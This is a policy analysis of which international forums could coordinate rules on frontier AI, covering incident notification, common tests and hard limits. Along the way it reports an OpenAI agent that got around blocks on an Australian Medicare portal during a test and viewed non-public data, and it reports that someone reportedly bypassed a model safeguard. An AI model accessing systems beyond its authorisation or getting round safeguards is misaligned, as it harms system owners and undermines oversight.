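# Choosing Between the G7, the OECD, the UN and Standards Bodies to Coordinate Rules on Frontier AI

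## What needs coordinating, and which forums could do it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, usually one that generates text, images or computer code. The newest models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are examples. The frontier moves as the technology improves, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, and a rule that sets a fixed threshold will become outdated.

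Many governments want common rules for frontier AI models but disagree about where to write them. Some favour the G7, a small group of rich democracies. Others prefer the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body known for statistics and policy advice, or the United Nations, which has 193 member states. Standards bodies, which write specifications for products ranging from plugs to software, may work out much of the technical detail.

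### Why one country's rules fall short

Very few countries build frontier models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts, puts the American share of computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, while more than a billion people worldwide use conversational AI every week. Most governments are therefore trying to regulate a product that foreign companies make under foreign law. The panel also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so many governments could not examine them even if they had access.

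In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, and the company disabled access to them. The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* reports that many European and British officials took this as a reminder of how much they rely on American suppliers.

The same month, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) got around blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI researchers had asked it to look up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but no individual's private data. OpenAI noticed the activity in August. It told the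 Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, 84 days after the first access according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The harm seems to have been slight. Australia has laws against computer intrusion, but they were of little use while only employees of a foreign company knew about this one.

Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China, so those two countries' laws could in principle cover most of the field without any international agreement. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, expects something similar. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes him describing a future of "national frameworks applied globally", with company policies reaching users wherever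 they live. Other countries would then depend on Washington and Beijing choosing to write rules, and would have no part in writing them.

### Four levels of coordination

"Coordination" covers arrangements that cost a government very different amounts of freedom. It helps to separate four.

Sharing information is the least demanding form of coordination. One government tells another about an incident, a newly discovered weakness or a test result, and each remains free to decide how to respond. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, for example, a handful of governments and ten AI companies promised to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

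Aligning definitions and tests goes further. Countries agree on what counts as a serious incident or a dangerous capability, and on how to measure it, while each keeps its own law. The G7 digital ministers (2026) made a modest start in May by agreeing to open discussions on making different AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. The Paris signatories were more ambitious on paper, committing to a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, loss of human control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository.

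Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or approvals as sufficient, so a developer whose model had passed in Britain would not have to repeat the process in Japan. This saves developers time and money, but the regulator in the second country has to trust a foreign inspector with the safety of its own public. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models, and in 2024 many of them formed an international network. One of its purposes, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), was to promote the mutual recognition of national risk assessments.

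Binding limits are the most demanding level, because a government gives up the right to let its own companies do something. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would monitor each country's regulation of frontier developers. To support this, a separate agreement would bar states without a certified system of regulation from importing the advanced chips that the largest training runs need. According to the paper, building such institutions may take years or decades.

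The levels depend on one another. A regulator cannot sensibly accept a foreign test result without knowing what the test measured, and nobody can establish that a developer crossed a limit without an agreed way to measure it. The order of difficulty is only approximate, though. Two governments might agree on a shared glossary long before either would disclose a software vulnerability that its intelligence agencies were using.

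### Three example rules

The best forum for one rule may be a poor forum for another, so it is worth fixing on three.

- Rule (a), incident notification: a government that learns of a serious AI incident must tell the other governments concerned.
- Rule (b), common tests: a developer must put a frontier model through an agreed set of tests before releasing it.
- Rule (c), a hard limit: no developer, in any country, may cross a stated line.

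Rule (a) makes information sharing a duty. To carry it out, governments need a common definition of "serious", or each will report what suits it. They also need domestic laws that require companies to inform them, since a government cannot pass on what it does not know. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to inform the US government, which would then have had to inform the Australian government. Governments also need someone ready to receive the information. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI used a mailbox that Australian officials checked once a day and that tended to attract hoaxes.

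Rule (b) is a form of test alignment, and it moves toward mutual recognition if countries accept results from one another's laboratories. It applies only when a model is released, so it would not have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal, which ran on an internal model during a company's own evaluation. Negotiators could move the test earlier, to the point where a company starts using a model internally, but they would then be regulating research as well as products.

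Rule (c) is a binding limit. Negotiators could cap an input, such as the computing power used to train a single model, or prohibit a capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Computing power is easier to measure, but a capability is more directly related to the danger. Establishing that a model has a prohibited capability requires the kind of testing that rule (b) covers.

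Political leaders have already asked for versions of the first two. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders called in September for shared reporting of serious safety incidents and mandatory testing before deployment. They did not call for a hard limit, but proposed that UN member states explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states would not itself forbid anything, although governments might agree on a prohibition at such a meeting.

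### Soft law and binding law

Soft law consists of principles, codes and recommendations that governments or companies agree to without taking on a legal duty to follow them. Binding law creates such a duty, and between states it usually takes the form of a treaty, which obliges only the states that ratify it. Under a treaty on frontier AI, each state would normally promise to regulate the developers on its territory, and its domestic law would then bind them.

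Both 2026 declarations are soft law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the September call creates no agency, names no thresholds and requires no testing. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the Paris Call's content but predicted that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had not worked before. His warning is fair, but it is based on the record of the industry's voluntary standards, and promises between governments may fare better or worse.

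Soft law is attractive partly because governments can agree to it without ratification, and partly because there are few alternatives. Lamanauskas considers genuinely binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The US treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting in November, but neither the United States nor China signed the declaration (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

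A voluntary standard can also become binding if a parliament writes it into a statute or a large customer writes it into a contract. Breaking it then has legal consequences, even though the body that drafted it had no power to compel anyone.

### The forums

The G7 is the least formal of the candidates. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. According to Global Affairs Canada, its presidency rotates each year among the seven member states and sets that year's priorities. France held it in 2026 and the United States follows in 2027. The European Union also takes part, and the G7 Research Group's *What does the G stand for?* lists it as a member alongside the states that take turns hosting. G7 decisions are not legally binding. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* attributes their influence to the members' combined political and economic power, which leads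 other countries and organisations to look to them.

The other forums have permanent staff and written procedures. Three of them write standards: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the ITU.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Secretariat | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, plus the EU | Consensus | None; the presiding country does the work | None; political commitments only |
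| OECD | About 40 states, mostly high-income democracies | Mutual agreement; a member may abstain | Permanent, in Paris | Its Decisions bind members that do not abstain; its Recommendations, the form it chose for its AI principles, do not |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | One vote each; a simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions such as peace and security | Permanent, in New York | Resolutions only recommend, apart from internal matters such as the budget; a treaty binds the states that ratify it |
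| ISO | One national standards body per country | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Permanent, in Geneva | None; standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| IEC | One national committee per country | Same thresholds as ISO | Permanent, in Geneva | Same as ISO |
| ITU | 194 states, with companies and universities taking part in technical work | Usually consensus in expert study groups | Permanent, in Geneva | Its technical Recommendations are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |

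Membership and decision rules affect who has power in each forum. The United States can block a G7 statement or an OECD Recommendation by withholding agreement. It cannot block a General Assembly resolution, but it can vote against one and then ignore it. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but it has a vote in the General Assembly and a place in all three standards bodies. In ISO and the IEC, the voting members are national standards organisations, many of them private or only partly public, and engineers from the companies whose products the standard will cover do much of the drafting.

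The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state when it finds a threat to international peace. It took up AI at a meeting in September 2026. The United States and China are among the five of its 15 members with a veto, so the Council could act on frontier AI only if neither objected.

Governments can use more than one forum. The G7 already relies on OECD staff to support the questionnaire through which companies report on their use of its voluntary code for AI developers, which came out of the Hiroshima Process. A treaty could also leave its technical tests to a standards body. But some forum must still settle each rule, and the people asking for rules disagree on which. The two initiators of the September call differ in emphasis. In DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb,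 says he would personally prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN's name. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, would welcome work on the matter by the G7 and the larger G20 because they are more focused.

Company heads disagree about who should take part. At the G7 summit in June, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed cooperation that included trade in chips and critical components without China, while OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to set globally accepted standards for testing. A government has to decide which forum suits each of three tasks, namely incident notification, common tests and a hard limit, and what it would give up in each case in membership, speed or legal force.

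## Which countries a rule must cover

Whether a forum has the right members depends on how one country's effort combines with another's. *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, describes the main ways efforts combine to produce goods that benefit everyone, including people who contributed nothing. These differences help explain why seven countries might be enough for one rule on frontier AI and far too few for another.

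### How national efforts combine

In the simplest case, the result depends only on the sum of every country's efforts. A tonne of carbon dioxide saved in Chile helps the climate as much as a tonne saved in Canada.

Hirshleifer also imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the stretch of sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. This is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. The search for a vaccine is the opposite case, because one laboratory's success can serve the whole world even if all the others fail.

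Suppose three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9 on some common scale. If efforts add up, their protection is the sum, 16. If the weakest effort decides, it is the minimum, 2. If the best single effort serves all, it is the maximum, 9. If a fourth country stays outside the agreement and does nothing, the sum and the maximum stay the same, but the minimum falls to zero, so one outsider can leave every country unprotected when the weakest effort decides.

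Hirshleifer also found that people are less tempted to free-ride when the weakest contribution determines everyone's protection, because a citizen who builds too low a flood wall floods his own land too. This is mildly encouraging for arms-control-style limits on AI, but it assumes that the participants roughly agree on how bad the harm would be. A government that thinks the danger is remote, or expects a lasting advantage from exceeding the limits first, will do too little to restrain its own developers.

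Incident notification comes closest to a rule whose total benefit is the sum of what each country contributes. Each government that reports gives the others warnings they would not otherwise have had, and those warnings remain useful even if another government reports nothing. Some governments can contribute far more than others, because each can pass on only what it learns from companies within its reach. A scheme could therefore begin with a few reporting countries, provided that they include the ones where the developers are based. Many more countries would need to receive the warnings, because an incident can do damage anywhere.

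Common tests involve two jobs, one of which is devising the test. Once one capable institute has worked out how to measure whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, other countries can use the method. Few countries have an institute with the expertise to devise such a test. The US has one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release under agreements listed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

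Applying the test is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a developer in a country that does not require the test can release an untested model. If people can download that model, they can run it anywhere. So every country with a frontier developer would have to require the tests, though a handful of countries could write them. A country with a large market could also ban the sale of untested models there, which would give it some influence over foreign developers' sales but much less over free downloads.

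If the harm that a hard limit is meant to prevent could spread from a single model, one developer exceeding the limit could be enough to cause it. The agreement must therefore include every country where a developer could exceed the limit. Other countries can be left out for now, but more will need to join as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. If the agreement caps computing power, it must also include the countries that host large data centres for foreign customers.

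### Where the frontier is

The United States has 75% of top-500 computing power and China has 15%, according to The Standard's summary of the UN panel's report, which leaves 10% for all other countries. The G7 therefore has at least 75% but less than 85% of this capacity if the United States is included, and less than 10% if it is not.

For rules that bind developers, the G7 is mainly a forum in which the other six countries and the EU try to influence the United States. The six bring large markets and some expertise in testing, but a G7 limit that the United States did not enforce would leave most frontier AI development unaffected.

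The shares are also a weaker guide to China's position than they seem, because they cover only the largest machines and show where those machines are, not which companies use them. Chinese firms rent capacity in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that such rentals were on course to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, with smuggled chips supplying another 7% (The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). Those forecasts predate new American restrictions. Moreover, a single developer does not need a whole country's capacity to train a strong model.

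The models themselves are better evidence of how close China is. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In late 2026 these were some months behind the best publicly released American models, and presumably further behind the models American companies keep in-house. In September, Donald Trump claimed a larger lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", adding that some people say two (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He was explaining why he did not want to share the technology, and cited no measurement, so the figure has little value as an estimate.

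### Can a forum without China contain the risk?

The argument that it cannot has four premises:

1. Chinese developers can build models with the dangerous capabilities, or soon will be able to.
2. The harm from such a model would not stay in China.
3. China will not hold its developers to a limit that it had no part in writing.
4. The forum's members have no other way to keep Chinese developers below the limit.

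If all four are true, a limit agreed in the G7 or the OECD will fail however faithfully the members keep it.

The claim about Chinese capability looks right, if "soon" means a year or two. The usual reply is that the leading developers are still mostly in G7 states, which in practice means the United States. The first developer to reach a new capability threshold will probably be American, so a rule binding American companies would apply to it. That has some value, because a few months' delay could give governments and companies time to fix software that a more capable model could attack. But the delay would last only until developers outside the rule caught up, and American companies would use up their lead by waiting.

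Few would dispute that harm from frontier AI could cross borders. Anyone can copy an open-weight model to another country in minutes, and the developer cannot recall it. In the Medicare case, an American company's agent entered an Australian government system without anyone having planned it. Some AI harms stay within one country, such as bad advice from a chatbot used only there, but people don't propose hard limits for those harms.

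China might restrain its developers even if it had not helped to write the rule, since governments also restrain companies for domestic reasons. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes first and that China should not hold back its industry needlessly. But he would restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, both men were objecting to calls for more caution that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had published on 30 November.

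These are advisers' views, and Beijing may not follow them. But they suggest that China could adopt its own duty to report incidents, and perhaps its own tests, without joining a Western forum. A hard limit is more difficult, because a government that stops its companies at a limit will probably want proof that its rival's companies have stopped there too.

The same doubt applies to the United States. Trump told reporters in September that his country "is not going to be putting on brakes". The country least likely to accept a hard limit could well be a founding member of the G7. Such a limit requires the right countries to take part in the negotiations, but they may still not agree to one.

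American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, are one possible source of leverage. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres in third countries (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Perfect enforcement could close off the rented and smuggled capacity that the Institute for Progress expected to make up nearly two-fifths of China's advanced computing power, but enforcement will be imperfect and American policy changes often. Washington already licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, and Trump has suggested allowing sales of the company's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

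The G7 does not control all of the supply chain either. ASML, a major maker of chipmaking equipment, is based in the Netherlands, which is not a G7 member. According to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*, a bill in the US Congress could force foreign firms such as ASML to stop supplying and servicing that equipment in China. The US has also formed a group called Pax Silica to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories, including the Netherlands and the EU, while Taiwan has endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. If export controls are the main source of leverage, Pax Silica is a better place to coordinate rules than the G7.

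China has leverage of its own. It has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and on 24 November it extended the suspension. But its commerce ministry said that the new chip rules broke understandings between the two presidents, and warned of countermeasures. Chip controls may slow Chinese developers, but they give them no reason to test models or report incidents, and may also make Beijing less willing to discuss testing or reporting. Benefits reserved for members might also persuade China to join, but only if it valued them more than the freedom it would give up.

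The argument is therefore strong for a hard limit and fairly weak for incident notification, and it hardly applies to devising tests. A limit agreed without China might still be useful as a temporary measure, or as an offer that China could later match.

### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The smallest forum that includes both leading countries is direct talks between the United States and China. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials thought the talks would benefit Washington even without an agreement, because it would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

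The May summit also set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations observed that this wording appeared to exclude AI and advanced semiconductors. The two governments could therefore discuss AI safety without first settling their dispute over chips, but neither could easily trade a concession on one for a concession on the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in the United States in September, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text on "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and a Chinese text on "AI". This difference is probably harmless, but neither announcement,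 as quoted, defines an incident. That gap is more serious because each side can still decide for itself what to report.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

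Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published their statement. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions, but Bessent's account is the only record of it.

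By late November the United States and China had begun work on incident notification and planned to compare testing practices. Another round of talks was set for the 27th. They had not announced any limit on development. These steps are modest, but they took only about six months and involve the two countries with 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's count. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular dialogue could help build that habit even if individual meetings produce little.

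But the arrangement depends heavily on two men. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump's party lost control of both chambers of Congress in November, and one analyst told CNA that this had reduced his ability to deliver what he promises. Other countries also have no claim to what the two tell each other. If a Chinese model caused an incident in Indonesia, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not oblige anyone to inform the Indonesian government.

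### The G20

The G20 includes both countries and most of the other large economies. Its members are 19 states, including Australia, India, Brazil and South Korea, plus the European Union and the African Union. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026), they account for 85% of world output and two-thirds of the world's people. On paper, this membership suits a hard limit because it includes the countries that could cross it now and many that might be able to later, and is still small enough to meet as a single group.

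There is a modest precedent for writing a text in a narrow forum first and seeking wider agreement afterwards. In 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from those that the OECD, a mostly Western body, had adopted a few weeks earlier. The principles are non-binding and general, so endorsing them committed governments to little.

The immediate prospects are poor. G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral near Miami (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). The United States, which holds the presidency, has chosen three priorities: reducing regulatory burdens, securing affordable energy, and promoting innovation in AI and other new technologies. A limit on frontier models would fit badly with the first and third. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the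 United States had removed much of the agenda's substance. The most important conversation about AI in Miami may be between Trump and Xi, who plan to meet there for the fourth time this year.

The guest list for the G20 summit in Miami shows how much depends on the host. Trump has excluded South Africa, a full member, and the White House has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who usually attend. Сега's *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20* lists Finland, Norway and the Netherlands among the guests, so the two initiators of the September call for control of frontier AI will at least be present. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, the year the United States chairs the G7. A government that wants frontier safety on a leaders' agenda may find the G20 more receptive than the G7 that year.

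### What happened as the AI summits grew

A series of international AI summits is a rough test of what happens when membership widens. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the later ones. None of their declarations is binding.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | What the text was about |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Risks from the most capable models, and shared research into them |
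| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Severe risks, and work on thresholds at which a model would become too dangerous without safeguards |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI: access, jobs, energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Wider access to AI, skills, and voluntary cooperation on trustworthy systems |

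Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled and the focus moved away from frontier risk. The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Ministers in Seoul promised to work on risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. In New Delhi, the United States and China again signed the same text, but it committed them to little on safety.

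One explanation is that new members bring different priorities. Many countries that do not build frontier models worry more about being left out of the technology than about its most extreme dangers. Consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July, fit this explanation. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked help with building national capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

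The four summits do not prove this, however, because they are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of host and political timing. Each had a different host, which chose the agenda, and the US government changed between Seoul and Paris. Bletchley is also a partial counterexample, since both the United States and China signed its text, which had the clearest warning about frontier risk. Two important countries did not sign the Paris statement, although it required very little.

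The broad declaration at Bletchley recognised the danger of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group that included the United States, the EU and Singapore, but not China, backed government testing of new models before and after release. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. One of them was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, although China did not sign the ministers' statement. A voluntary rule can evidently reach a company in a country that has not signed up, but only for as long as the company chooses to follow it.

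### The Medicare breach as a hard case

Australia is in the OECD and the G20 but not the G7. It builds no leading frontier model, so a hard limit could probably work without it for now. But in June 2026 it was the country that most needed to be included in incident notification.

The agent first entered the Medicare portal on about 18 June, counting back from OpenAI's email. The G7 leaders had ended their summit at Évian a day earlier. Tanner and colleagues report that incident sharing was among the subjects there. France had brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions as partners.

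If the G7 had adopted a binding rule at Évian requiring members to notify each other, the United States would have had to warn any other affected member once OpenAI reported the activity. But no other member was affected, and Australia, which is not in the G7, would have had no right to be told anything. The channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia either.

An OECD rule would have covered Australia, but only by luck, because the Medicare portal was not chosen for Australia's memberships. A similar agent could have entered a government system in Kenya or Vietnam, which belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD. A G20 rule would not have covered them either. Only a universal body includes every country that could be a victim. China, which wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)), could use this point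 to support its position.

A simpler remedy is for G7 members to promise to notify any affected government, whether or not it belongs to the group. In the Medicare case, a promise by the United States alone would have been enough, as long as American law required OpenAI to report to Washington. Members would probably insist on an exception for warnings that would reveal a weakness the receiving government could exploit elsewhere.

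Even so, outsiders would be worse off than members, because they would have no say in what counts as a serious incident and no meeting where they could complain if a warning never came.

No choice of members would have removed the whole delay, because OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice the activity and nobody could have told Australia before then.

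## What holds a club together

The more effort a rule requires from governments, the more each would prefer to leave that effort to others. A small group of countries can sometimes overcome this problem by offering its members a benefit that outsiders cannot get.

### What makes a group a club

A club is a small group of states that chooses its own members and can reserve some benefits of cooperation for them. The idea comes from *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), in which the economist James Buchanan studied goods that fall between private ones, such as bread, and public ones, such as national defence. A shared swimming pool is the usual example. Several families can use it at once, a fence keeps everyone else out, and each swimmer enjoys it less when it gets too crowded.

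Buchanan asked how many members such a club should have. Suppose a pool costs 100 a year to run, and each member adds crowding that every member would pay 1 a year to avoid. With five members, each pays 20 and puts up with crowding worth 5, for a total of 25. The best size is ten members, where the total falls to 20. With twenty, it rises back to 25 because the added crowding outweighs the smaller bill.

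Sharing access to a powerful AI model also causes crowding, in the form of added risk. Anthropic's Mythos models are very good at finding flaws in software, and each organisation with access is another place from which a model could leak or be misused. When Anthropic previewed the first version in April 2026, it gave access only to a select group of vetted institutions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

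A club depends more on excluding outsiders from its benefits than on being small. Seven governments that publish a set of principles are a small group but hardly a club, because any country can adopt the principles and every country benefits if the seven follow them. The G7's voluntary code for AI developers is of this kind, as is the Paris Call of November 2026, which remains open to new supporters according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

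Governments can withhold some benefits, which economists call excludable. These include restricted models, advanced chips and sensitive information. Britain and Canada agreed in October to improve their exchange of AI security information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). For sensitive reports, they agreed to use the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

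### Why agreements stay small

No court or police force can make a sovereign state keep most of its promises. Economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) therefore examines which agreements would survive on self-interest alone. It defines an agreement as self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

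In a simple version of the model, a country that exercises restraint, such as by holding back a class of dangerous AI models, loses 1 unit and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. A country acting alone would lose 0.7 overall, so it would have no reason to act. If *k* countries act together, each ends up with 0.3*k* − 1, which is a loss of 0.1 with three members and a gain of 0.2 with four.

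A club of four is stable. If one member left, the remaining three would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they would stop. Every country would then get zero, including the one that left, which would have got 0.2 by staying.

The four will carry on whether or not a fifth country joins. If the fifth joins, it gets 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5. If it stays out, it benefits from the other four's restraint without restraining itself and gets 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it will free-ride.

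A country that exercises restraint gives up 1 and gets back 0.3, so its net loss is 0.7. A members-only benefit worth more than 0.7 changes its decision. But countries may value the same benefit differently. A country that can build a reasonable substitute might value access to the members' models at only 0.4 and would still stay out.

| Value of the members-only benefit to the fifth country | If it joins | If it stays out | Better choice |
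|---|---|---|---|
| No such benefit | 0.5 | 1.2 | Stay out |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Join |
| 0.4, because it has a substitute | 0.9 | 1.2 | Stay out |

The sixth country and the tenth face the same threshold of 0.7. In a world of ten countries, universal restraint would give each a payoff of 2, or 20 in total. The stable agreement of four gives its members 0.2 each and the six outsiders 1.2 each, for a total of 8. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing agreements achieve the least when countries have the most to gain from cooperating.

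The model makes several assumptions:

- All countries are alike, and each knows the costs and benefits.
- Each country can see whether the others are restraining themselves, and members stop when restraint no longer pays.
- The benefits of restraint add up.
- Withholding the members-only benefit costs the members nothing, and its value does not fall as more countries join.

Frontier AI fits these assumptions badly. The United States has far more computing power than any other country, so its departure would end most agreements, while Italy's would barely affect them. Governments also cannot easily see what happens inside an AI laboratory. A hard limit is closer to a weakest-link problem, so the fifth country could not gain its 1.2 by free-riding, and the other four would have less reason to start without it.

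Some evidence suggests that governments keep promises even without a reward. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, puts G7 members' compliance with their summit commitments on AI and quantum technology at 74%, with the United States at 76%. Reputation may explain part of this. But governments also tend to promise what they already intend to do, and in Barrett's model they would keep a commitment that demands almost nothing of them even without a members-only benefit.

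### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, is the best-known attempt to work out how large a benefit or penalty a club needs. Members of his proposed club would adopt a minimum carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would be meant to make staying out expensive, so it would not depend on how much carbon went into a product.

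Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and used a computer model to find which of them would gain by joining a club, given what the others did. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton of carbon dioxide, and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survived. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in all or nearly all of the regions. At $50, it took about 5%. At $100, participation stayed low even with a 10% tariff.

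As Barrett's arithmetic would suggest, a modest penalty can support a modest obligation, but a demanding obligation may need a larger penalty than members are willing to impose. Similarly, countries might agree to report incidents in return for a small benefit but refuse to accept a hard limit for any benefit available.

The numbers do not carry over to AI. Nearly every country exports goods and so would be affected by a tariff, but losing access to an American AI model matters much less to a country with good models of its own. Tariffs also raise money for the countries that impose them, and in Nordhaus's model a modest tariff leaves those countries better off, which makes the threat believable. By contrast, a government that withholds an AI model costs its own companies sales.

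Nordhaus also wanted trade law changed to forbid retaliation against a climate club. No such law protects a club that withholds chips or models, and China has already threatened countermeasures against American chip rules. Finally, each member of a climate club controls its own tariff, so one member's change of policy would weaken the penalty without ending it. By contrast, in June 2026 a single government controlled the most attractive benefit an AI club could offer.

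### The access order and the Évian summit

On 12 June, three days before the G7 summit at Évian, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter put Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, with more safeguards for general use.

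The order covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said the government had not given it details of the security concern. As quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way around a safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from looking for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

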